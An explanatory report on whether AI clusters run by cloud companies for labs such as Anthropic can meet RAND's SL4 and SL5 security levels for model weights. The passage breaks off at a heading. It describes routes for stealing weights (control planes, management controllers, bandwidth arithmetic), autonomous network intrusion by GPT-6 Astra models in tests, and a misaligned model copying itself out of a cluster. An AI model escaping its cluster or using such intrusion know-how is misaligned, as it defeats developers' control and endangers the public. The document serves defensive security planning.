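# Can clusters built by Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for AI labs meet the highest proposed security levels for model weights?

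## Who runs a dedicated AI cluster and why its weights are a target

A dedicated AI cluster is a large group of AI processors that a cloud company builds or reserves for one AI developer and runs on the developer's behalf. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers at the largest scale. Amazon has built such a cluster for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Oracle has built one for OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. The developer (or "lab") trains and runs its models on the cluster, while the cloud company maintains the buildings, machines and network. The lab's most valuable file, which holds its model weights, is therefore stored on hardware that another company repairs and administers.

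How well anyone can protect model weights against foreign intelligence services is an open question. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The top two are meant to protect against attackers who work for states.

### What a thief gets

The file holds the model's weights. A language model is a very long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and training nudges those numbers to improve the output. The weights are their values when training ends, and they contain most of what the lab paid for. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

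The size of the file is simple arithmetic: the number of weights times the bytes that each one takes up. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe a shift in AI hardware to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit numbers, which means two bytes or one. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each therefore fills two terabytes. (The trillion is only an illustration, but RAND also puts frontier models in the terabytes.)

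A two-terabyte copy of the weights fits on a drive the size of a stick of gum, but nobody can memorize it or pass it on in conversation. Sending it takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and about six months at one megabit per second, which is why proposals for protecting weights so often include a cap on how fast data can leave the building.

A cluster also holds more than one copy of the weights. During training, it frequently saves a snapshot of them to storage, and while the model runs, they sit in memory next to the processors. An attacker could read the weights from either place, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one route to theft.

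According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file needs two more things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the model's architecture, the layout of the calculation that uses the weights, which a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

Most of a lab's safeguards stop working once a model's weights are stolen. The filters that screen requests, the logs and the staff who ban abusive accounts are all part of the lab's own service, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. Labs also train their models to refuse certain requests, but a thief can remove this training from the weights, as Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works on reaching RAND's top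 security level. The lab also can't recall or update a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to leaks of models from Meta and Mistral.

Training clusters are especially attractive to attackers because they hold unreleased models. Acharya and Delaney note in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that labs use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, and they consider these systems a prime target for states. Some internal versions have no safeguards for a thief to remove. Theo Bearman (2026), in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes these "helpful-only" models, which labs commonly keep for safety tests and research.

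### Who can reach what

The chip maker designs the processors and writes their firmware, the low-level code that runs on them. Nvidia does this for many clusters. Amazon also designs its own Trainium chips, so it is both chip maker and cloud company where it uses them. A chip maker has little need to enter the finished building, because it can affect the machines through their firmware. A flaw or hidden change in the firmware arrives with every unit, and later updates put new code on machines already in use.

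The builder puts up the halls and installs power, cooling and cabling, usually with many subcontractors. These workers can move freely around the site, which may create a security risk even before any weights are there. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, warns that attackers can plant backdoors in cables, cooling and power systems before the equipment is installed.

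The operator, which is the cloud company, has the widest access. Its technicians open the racks and swap parts. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, so people carrying spare parts are a common sight near the machines. The operator's administrators also work remotely, often over a management network separate from the one that carries the model's data. Most servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software even when the main processor is off. Guo and Tomlinson include these controllers among the threats to AI data centers, and IAPS names management networks as one path by which weights could leave.

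The lab is the tenant. Its engineers normally work remotely and never touch the servers. They load the weights and decide which colleagues may use them. The lab can encrypt the weights in storage and keep the keys, but a processor can only compute with unencrypted weights, so this protection ends when the model runs.

This division of labor makes RAND's levels harder to apply. RAND wrote its recommendations for the labs, but on a dedicated cluster the operator controls many of the measures, such as guards, visitor logs and searches for unauthorized devices. IAPS counts weaknesses where several vendors share responsibility among the most urgent to fix. Renting from a big cloud company is little assurance of security either, since RAND lists "data centers of cloud providers" as the physical security measure for SL1, the lowest level.

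### What "dedicated" leaves shared

"Dedicated" describes who may use the processors. In an ordinary cloud, several customers' programs can share a server. Guo and Tomlinson describe breakout attacks, in which an attacker escapes from one customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) into the server underneath or into neighboring memory. If the lab is the only customer on the hardware, it avoids this particular danger because no other customer's programs run there.

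The cluster may still share much else with the rest of the cloud. It may stand on a campus where other halls serve other customers, and the same technicians may work in all of them. Replacement parts may come from a regional warehouse. Administrators may also use the same accounts and software across the entire cloud, since using one set of tools for every site helps a hyperscaler keep its costs down. In that case, an attacker who steals a sufficiently powerful account could reach the lab's cluster without attacking it directly. Operators publish little about how much they share, so these arrangements are plausible but not established for any particular site.

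### Control planes, air gaps and trusted chips

The control plane is the software and accounts an operator uses to start, configure and administer machines, so anyone who controls it can change what the machines run. If a lab's engineer requests a thousand servers for the night, the control plane picks them, installs an operating system and connects them to the network. Guo and Tomlinson put these functions in a "management zone", separate from the zones for computing, storage and outside access.

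An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world. Its computers connect only to one another, and staff carry in software updates on, for example, a disk. This makes theft harder but not impossible, because digital access to air-gapped networks is one of the 38 attack routes on RAND's list. A model with paying customers has to answer them over the internet, so it cannot run on an air-gapped network while serving them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the top level, describes an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using models. The network can span several sites if the links between them are encrypted.

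A tenant that cannot visit its machines needs another way to check them, starting with a root of trust. This is a chip, or part of one, that holds secret keys and checks the first code a machine runs. If someone has tampered with the startup code, the check fails and the machine does not start.

Attestation builds on the root of trust and uses the hardware to produce signed proof of what the machine is and what software it runs. A lab could, for example, keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to machines whose proof matches a list of approved software.

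Confidential computing covers the remaining gap by protecting the weights while they are in use. The hardware keeps even the machine's administrator from reading the data being processed, so an operator's employee who copies a running server's memory gets only encrypted data. Together, these tools would let a lab trust the machine without trusting everyone who works for the operator.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. The 2026 draft standard still identifies gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not control their own memory isolation, which depends on a protected area in the server's general-purpose processor. They add that commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. This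 second gap is serious for a dedicated cluster because the operator's technicians have the physical access that such attacks require.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources a single operation can draw on. Each security level is meant to stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research secrets, reproduces the definitions, which are summarized below.

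| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | 10 (for outside groups) | Months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
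| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The jump from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the budgets alone show, because attackers from OC4 upward can also use state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The top countries can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. RAND groups insiders with the outside groups in OC3 because a robust defense against either takes comparable investment, although insiders have far fewer resources and much more access. An employee who works for a foreign government is harder to classify.

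An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, so neither level guarantees protection. The classes and levels also rest on expert judgment, drawn from interviews with 32 people, who agreed much more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. The levels that matter most for state attackers therefore have the weakest support. In 2024 RAND also stated that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

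### How far the labs have got

In the talk of 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were "somewhere around just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3", that a few advanced ones were perhaps starting on SL4 measures, and that some were much lower. Thiergart presented this as one expert's estimate and noted that none of it was publicly stated. It is worth taking seriously because Thiergart is in regular contact with the labs through work, but an outsider cannot check it. An undated summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, gives the same range, SL2 to SL3.

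A newer estimate is slightly higher. In May 2026 Bearman, who works on frontier security at IAPS, judged the security of frontier AI companies to be "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some measures closer to SL4. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing bandwidth, but it does this in the network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

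Bearman also lists three lapses at Anthropic from the spring of 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the unreleased Mythos Preview model, source code for the Claude Code application became public by mistake, and an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. Bearman takes these as signs of a low security baseline. None of the three is a reported theft of weights, so they are better evidence about everyday security practices than about the defenses around the weights. The contractor case is still a concern because a dedicated cluster depends on other companies' staff by design.

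All of these estimates rate labs, and none separates a lab's own security practices from those of the company running its machines. The two could differ widely. An operator might guard its halls to SL4 standards while the lab keeps a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server, and RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. It makes more sense to take each SL4 and SL5 requirement separately and ask whether an operator can meet it and how an outsider would know.

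Outsiders have little information for judging a cluster's security. IAPS found no security standard specifically for AI data centers. The NIST draft of July 2026 is a step toward one, but it covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to other work. Some labs publish part of their security practices. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request an external review of the company's risk reports. But these documents come from tenants, who may not see everything their operators do. Operators keep much of their security secret, with some justification, since a detailed description would also help attackers.

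Each requirement can therefore get one of four verdicts. Public documents may show that the operator meets it. It may be plausible that the operator meets it, if the known facts are consistent with that but don't show it. The published design may rule it out, as a permanent internet connection rules out an air gap. Or the operator may be unable to meet it, because only a chip maker, the tenant or a government could.

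## What Security Levels 4 and 5 require

The five security levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 must also meet every requirement of SL1 to SL3, and SL5 adds to all four. For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark, a list of measures that its experts estimated to be the minimum for stopping the matching class of attacker. The experts first scored how likely a single operation using each of the 38 attack routes was to succeed against an ordinary tech company. RAND then added each measure to the benchmark at the lowest level where the attack it blocks had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding. Eight of the routes are realistic only for state-level attackers, so a company that plans for criminals can easily overlook them.

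RAND meant the benchmarks as a guide for security teams and called them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company can reach the same goal in a different way, and the 2024 report doesn't set up a body to certify that the company has reached it.

SL3 already requires more than an ordinary cloud contract. Sensitive data must have its own cloud network, and RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work, not standard AWS. The machines that hold the weights must also not be shared with other organizations. A dedicated cluster should meet the rule against sharing almost by definition, but whether it meets the network rule depends on how the operator has set it up.

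### Security Level 4

At SL4 the weights stay in a "protected setup" that is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. The setup can be one server or a whole data center. If it is a whole data center, even traffic to the lab's own offices counts as leaving it. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet these requirements, though "a more boutique service" might. At minimum, the lab's hardware needs its own room, out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with outsiders.

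Hardware must limit how fast data can leave, for example through a cable that cannot carry more than a set amount. RAND suggests that the data leaving through all connections combined should total no more than 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says the right threshold needs more research. The devices at the boundary must be simple, special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs and accepts only a narrow set of requests, such as a prompt for the model to answer.

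Inside the boundary, SL4 calls for confidential computing where it is available. The protected area of the chip must withstand physical attack, generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, and run only audited, signed code that can output nothing but the model's answer.

Someone also has to audit the source code of all the hardware and validate it as secure. RAND described network cards and GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) as "a particularly large gap". This gap is serious for an AI cluster because those two components make up most of the machine. The software rules allow only approved applications to run, and RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code.

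Guards and electronic systems must prevent one or even two people from physically reaching the setup without further approval. Phones, laptops and USB sticks must stay outside. Monitoring logs must be sent over one-way links to a separate network, where an intruder cannot edit them. The lab also needs a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience dealing with state hackers.

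For SL4, RAND states that third parties must never have access to the weights or to the protected setup. Read strictly, this rule excludes every cluster that a cloud company runs, including dedicated ones, because the operator is a third party to the lab and its technicians enter the setup to replace broken parts. RAND probably did not intend this, given its remark about boutique services. It is more workable to read the rule as requiring the operator's staff to meet the same standards as the lab's own.

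SL4 also requires four independent security layers, up from two at SL3. Each layer should hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others, and reviewers treat the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system. This is because state attackers have many zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, so any layer may fail without warning. The requirement is hard for a hyperscaler to meet. If encryption, firewalls and access lists are all managed through the same control plane, an attacker with a powerful enough account could switch off all three, so they would count as one layer.

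### Security Level 5

RAND offers two ways to store weights at SL5. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expected labs to use for training and for any research that needs direct access to the weights. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave it per month, including data on disks and paper as well as any network traffic. Several people have to approve each removal. The storage device used must hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, and RAND suggests optical discs.

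The alternative is a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that use a secret key without revealing it. The authorities that vouch for websites' identities rely on them. RAND proposed a version that would hold a model's entire weights, answer queries and perform limited fine-tuning, but have no function for releasing the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other proposals and expected labs to use it for all production models. In 2024, RAND knew of no such module.

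The organization must make its own hardware or buy it from the few suppliers that a highly reliable and well-informed source has vetted and recommended. RAND gives the example of a short list from the national security community. Engineers must also formally verify the components that protect the weights, which means proving mathematically that their design meets its specification.

Protection must match that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the US category for closely held intelligence, though RAND does not insist on formal government accreditation. Armed guards must protect the site, and nobody may work on the system alone. Staff must also inspect every device in the isolated network frequently, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables.

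Inspecting an AI cluster every week would take a lot of labor. If a cluster had 10,000 servers and each took ten minutes to inspect, the work would take about 1,670 hours a week, or 42 people working full time. The rule against working alone doubles that to 84 people. A large training cluster can have considerably more servers, so an operator would probably have to automate the inspections or seal the racks, and then persuade someone that this was equivalent.

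SL5 also puts security ahead of availability. If the only way to fix a fault is to plug in an outside device, the system must stay down. This is a difficult rule for cloud providers because they sell uptime. SL5 also raises the number of independent security layers to eight.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". This verdict did not rest on any scientific obstacle, since the report deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might turn out to be infeasible. But companies could not buy several of the remaining measures, such as the new security modules, and RAND thought that completing the list would probably take help from the national security community. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's description of its own project, similarly states that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the default path, labs will probably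 automate AI research before reaching it.

### What the experts disputed

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 differed almost as widely as possible. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker, which would make most of SL4 unnecessary. Others claimed that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation, which would make SL5 unachievable.

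The most controversial measures were those that would slow a lab down. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. The cap on outgoing data also caused "heated debate". Supporters thought it extremely useful and expected it to barely affect legitimate work, while critics thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work.

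The experts also agreed more on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which mattered most. An operator that meets nine-tenths of the SL4 measures therefore cannot claim nine-tenths of the protection, because nobody knows how much the missing measures contribute.

### The draft standard of 2026

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists only SL5's changes to that catalogue. This version is limited to measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. The aim is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

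The draft's unfinished list of acknowledgments includes security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google Cloud, but nobody identified as working at Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. The list includes only people who wanted to be named, so the three companies may still have taken part.

Thiergart and colleagues designed for a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. They argue that at that point, more of a model's value comes from work inside the lab than from sales, which is why their design makes no provision for outside customers.

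The air-gapped SL5 network can include city offices as well as data centers if each location meets the same rules. The network contains weight enclaves, the isolated parts where systems access the weights directly. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network cable may join one enclave directly to another. If a transfer is too large for an enclave's limited outgoing connection, staff carry the data on encrypted disks.

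This severely restricts training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They suggest that couriers could bring the updates together once a day for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but call the idea speculative.

Ordinary links between facilities of the SL5 network must pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one does not expose the traffic. The idea comes from a "Rule of Two" that the US National Security Agency applies to commercial equipment carrying classified data. Traffic from a weight enclave also needs hardened and alarmed conduits wherever it leaves the secure area, even when encrypted. The draft is stricter here than US government rules for secure rooms, which require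 such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

The buildings meet the standards for a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), the type of room where US agencies handle classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. The buildings have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

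Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal the data it is processing, a problem that security agencies call TEMPEST. The draft therefore requires shielding around the secure area and, for machines that process protected models, around each rack. The rack shielding must reduce signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide band of frequencies. Shielded racks, like continuous walls, are much easier to plan in advance than to add to a hall full of running machines.

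Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot experiment there in interactive sessions, as they do for much machine-learning work. Experiments run elsewhere in the SL5 network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. The processors themselves must enforce the restriction on code, along with several other protections that current accelerators only partly provide. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers have to request such features while a chip is still being designed. The draft also sets up five tiers of vetting and access for staff.

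The draft has a long list of open questions, and several concern the foundations of the design:

- whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help;
- whether anyone can reliably detect training data or prompts that an attacker has crafted to corrupt a model;
- whether long-distance links can be safe from states at all, even with several encryption devices in series;
- whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time;
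- how low the cap on outgoing data should be;
- whether an enclave needs its own rack, its own room or its own building.

Another open question is who decides that a site complies. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, whereas the government accredits a real SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. For a dedicated cluster, the draft also doesn't settle whether the officer should belong to the operator, which built the site, or to the tenant, which has the most to lose.

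### How fast two terabytes can leave

The cap on outgoing data is the easiest of these measures to check with arithmetic. The following figures are illustrative and use the two-terabyte file from the previous section, which holds a trillion weights at two bytes each.

| Outgoing rate | What it corresponds to | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 25 kbit/s | SL4's suggested 5 percent a year | 20 years |
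| 150 kbit/s | SL5's 50 GB a month | 40 months |
| 1 Mbit/s | A slow home connection | 185 days |
| 32 Mbit/s | A million tokens a second, 4 bytes each | 6 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | An ordinary data center link | 27 minutes |

The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for a model of this size, because RAND set one as a percentage and the other in gigabytes. The two limits are equal for a model of 12 terabytes. Since the levels are cumulative, an SL5 site would have to stay within both limits.

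A thief may not need the whole file. Models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which shrinks two terabytes to 500 gigabytes and cuts the time needed to copy them at one megabit per second from 185 days to 46. Part of a model may also be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. On that basis, even one megabit per second is too fast, because a thief could copy 200 gigabytes in less than three weeks.

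The method is hard to apply when a site serves customers. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at four bytes per token, sends out four megabytes every second. At that rate, it sends out two terabytes, the size of the weights, in about six days and 63 times that much in a year. SL4's suggested cap would allow the whole site about 800 tokens per second, enough to answer 16 people at once at 50 tokens per second each.

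A lab might get around this by dividing its cluster into about 1,260 small ones, each with a separate cap, because RAND allows several protected setups with their own copies of the weights. Together, the small clusters could produce the million tokens. But they would all hold the same weights and probably run the same software, so an attacker who found a way into one could use it on the others and evade the caps by taking a different part of the weights from each.

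A busy commercial service therefore cannot rely mainly on limiting outgoing bandwidth. The operator has to let the data out and make sure that it consists only of answers. This requires greater reliance on SL4's other measures: boundary hardware that passes only simple requests and replies, signed code that can output only the model's response, and monitoring for unusual traffic. All of these are harder to verify than the capacity of a cable.

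Thiergart and colleagues save bandwidth by processing more inside the enclave, for instance by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the conclusion. That helps a lab's own researchers but not paying customers, because the SL5 network has no outside connection. A lab that wants to sell the same model has to keep another copy of the weights elsewhere, so the model is only as safe as that copy. RAND has since argued, in a design published in 2026, that SL5 protection for running models can be built now.

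### AI systems as attackers

In 2024, RAND defined its attacker classes by the people, time and money put into an operation. AI systems have since made all three a poorer guide to what an attacker can do.

The clearest evidence comes from a simulated company network named Zero Energy. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest test network, and its designers did not plant a route in for the models to find. A model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026.

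Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, which is an amateur's budget in RAND's scheme.

The test conditions favored the attacker. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. Because the public version has those safeguards, most companies have good reason to worry less about the result. Anyone guarding weights has much less reason for reassurance, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and a state that steals a strong model can use it to help steal others.

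Zero Energy was not an SL4 facility, and GPT-6 Astra failed most of the challenges in another test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation Irregular carried out with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But SecurityWeek reports that Astra found two zero-days on its own and, in a separate test, took full control of a hardened operating system by combining several flaws. Before releasing the model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra belonged in its "Critical" category, which covers models that can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without human help.

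Real attacks have so far been less exotic. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. Attackers were using cheap open models to exploit familiar mistakes faster. An operator that already meets SL3 should have few such mistakes left, though one forgotten server may be enough to let an attacker in.

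These results matter most for the independent layers. RAND asked for four at SL4 and eight at SL5 because it assumed that only well-resourced attackers would have a steady supply of zero-days. If AI makes zero-days easy to find, criminal groups could soon test defenses in ways that RAND expected only from states, and SL3's two layers will look inadequate. An air gap, guards and a hardware cap on outgoing data hold up better, because skill at finding software flaws does not by itself get an attacker past physical barriers or raise the cap.

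The attacker could also be the model inside the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster. Their first draft has no measures specifically for this case, but the air gap and the cap on outgoing data also apply to the model.

### Grading a cluster and dividing the work

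Each requirement gets one of four verdicts: shown, plausible, contradicted or beyond the operator. A measure counts as shown only if public documents describe it in enough detail to match it to the requirement.

A lack of public information about a control does not show that the control is absent. Under SL4, organizations are supposed to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive, so a site that followed the benchmark closely would publish very little about them, though a careless site might publish just as little. An undocumented measure can therefore be rated plausible at best, and it can be rated contradicted only if a known fact about the design conflicts with it.

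Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues divide their measures between an operator and a tenant. The division below is based on who controls the equipment on a dedicated cluster. The operator can do most of the building work alone, but it has little control over the requirements for processors and suppliers unless it designs its own chips.

| Measure | Level | Who has to act | Whose help they need |
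|---|---|---|---|
| Separate room or building for the lab's machines | SL4 | Operator | Tenant, to pay for it |
| Guards, entry logs, ban on phones and laptops | SL4 | Operator | None |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | SL4 | Operator | Tenant, to work within it |
| Confidential computing that withstands physical attack | SL4 | Chip maker | Operator and tenant, to deploy it |
| Source-code audit of all hardware | SL4 | Chip maker | Operator, for its own equipment |
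| Only approved and signed code near the weights | SL4 and SL5 | Tenant | Operator and chip maker, to enforce it |
| Four or eight independent layers | SL4 and SL5 | Operator and tenant together | Chip maker |
| Completely isolated network | SL5 | Operator | Tenant, to give up outside access |
| SCIF-type construction and shielding | SL5 | Operator | Government, if it is to accredit the site |
| Two encryption devices from different suppliers | SL5 (draft) | Operator | Government, for military-grade devices |
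| Security modules that hold whole models | SL5 | Chip maker | Tenant, to adapt its models |
| Hardware only from extremely reliable sources | SL5 | Operator | Government, to recommend suppliers |
| Vetting that can detect foreign agents | SL5 | Operator and tenant | Government, for intelligence and legal powers |

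## Amazon's Project Rainier, built for Anthropic

Project Rainier is a group of Amazon data centers that use Trainium, the company's own AI chip. Anthropic uses the cluster to train Claude and run it for customers. In October 2025, less than a year after announcing the project, Amazon declared the cluster fully operational with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Amazon said it provided more than five times the computing power that Anthropic had used to train its earlier models.

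Each server holds 16 chips, so half a million chips come to about 31,000 servers. Four servers joined by fast cables form an "UltraServer", and a second network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), links the UltraServers within and between data centers.

The main campus is on former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana, and has grown quickly. The research group Epoch AI tracks it through satellite images, permits and press reports. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that 18 buildings were operating by October 2026, with 1,037 megawatts of power for computing. Another 14 would bring the campus to 1,925 megawatts in early 2028. (The opening dates partly come from rules of thumb, such as five months after the roof is finished.)

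In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips. It also committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and secured up to five gigawatts of new capacity, with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of 2026. The agreement expands inference for Claude in Asia and Europe, so even perfect security at the Indiana campus would protect only some copies of the weights.

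### What the companies have disclosed

Amazon's announcement describes the chips, the network and the cooling water, but neither it nor Anthropic's April 2026 announcement mentions guards, staff access or audits. Amazon's general cloud security rules may well apply in New Carlisle, but an outsider could not tell from that which SL4 measures the campus meets.

Anthropic's security standard gives some idea of the threats Amazon had to build for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic applied to models above a certain level of risk. The standard covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies, Anthropic's employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not attacks by states using novel methods against a chosen target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard for those later.

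SL4 starts roughly where Anthropic's published standard stopped. If Anthropic was not yet asking for protection against targeted state operations when Amazon built the first halls, Amazon had little commercial reason to pay for it. Amazon may still have built in more protection than the standard required.

### Isolation and the control plane

Anthropic probably has the machines to itself. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports three campuses with over 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, all meant for Anthropic's training. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* describes the first seven buildings as used only for Claude. Exclusive use would satisfy SL3's rule against sharing machines and SL4's requirement for a separate room. It is plausible that the project meets both, but this has not been shown,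 because neither Amazon nor Anthropic has described the arrangement in detail.

As publicly described, the cluster as a whole is not air-gapped, because Claude's customers reach it over the internet. Data halls that serve many customers also cannot stay within SL4's suggested cap on outgoing data. Amazon could isolate some halls for training and leave the rest connected, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic has announced such a split.

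Administrative access is harder to judge. Amazon calls Rainier an "EC2 UltraCluster". EC2 is the service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents computers to the public, so the name suggests that Anthropic gets its machines through the same control plane as other AWS customers. If so, an attacker who stole a sufficiently privileged administrator account elsewhere in AWS might also be able to use it in New Carlisle.

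But a product name is weak evidence, because Amazon could run a separate copy of the EC2 software for one campus, much as it runs separate cloud regions for classified US government work. Ontiveros and colleagues also count Anthropic among the "bare metal" customers, who rent whole servers without the operator's software for dividing them up. This removes one place from which an operator could read the weights. Amazon still has to start, reinstall and repair the servers, though its Nitro cards are meant to keep administrators out of customers' data.

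A separate control plane is therefore plausible, although the little that Amazon has published suggests a shared one. Amazon could clear up much of the uncertainty by disclosing whether administrators from the rest of AWS can log in to the systems that manage New Carlisle. Disclosing this would help an attacker very little.

### One facility or several

Amazon's network connects UltraServers across data centers, which seems to conflict plainly with the single-facility rule that Thiergart and colleagues set for weight enclaves. How serious the conflict is depends on how far apart the data centers are.

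At first, most of Rainier's data centers may have been close together. Epoch AI cites an October 2025 interview in which AWS's chief executive said Indiana alone had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Amazon gave about the same number for all of Rainier, so the "multiple data centers" in its announcement could largely have been the seven buildings then running in New Carlisle.

The draft doesn't define "facility", so it is unclear whether a whole campus could count as one. It does allow enclave traffic to travel between buildings if the cables run through hardened, alarmed conduits. But when Thiergart and colleagues ask how large an enclave's physical boundary should be, the options they list are a rack, a room and a building. Counting a campus of 18 buildings as one facility would be a broad reading of the term.

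Links between distant sites are a clearer violation. Amazon calls the Indiana county "one of the Project Rainier sites", and *Amazon’s Constellation of Compute*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, mentions further data centers in Mississippi. According to Data Center Frontier's *Amazon’s Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* (2025), "geographically dispersed infrastructure" operates as one training system. Amazon's announcement describes a network between data centers but doesn't mention a training run that spans several states. If Anthropic trains one model across states, the design violates the draft.

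The rule is hard to satisfy because a full set of training updates contains about as many numbers as the model has weights. Under SL4's suggested cap, a site could send out only one such set in 20 years, but a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the updates or sending them less often, but the reduction would have to be enormous.

Anthropic could instead keep each training run inside one building, but it would lose most of the benefit of such a large cluster. The cluster was five times as powerful as Anthropic's previous training capacity, so if the seven original buildings shared the chips equally, each would provide about 70 percent of that earlier capacity.

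### The buildings

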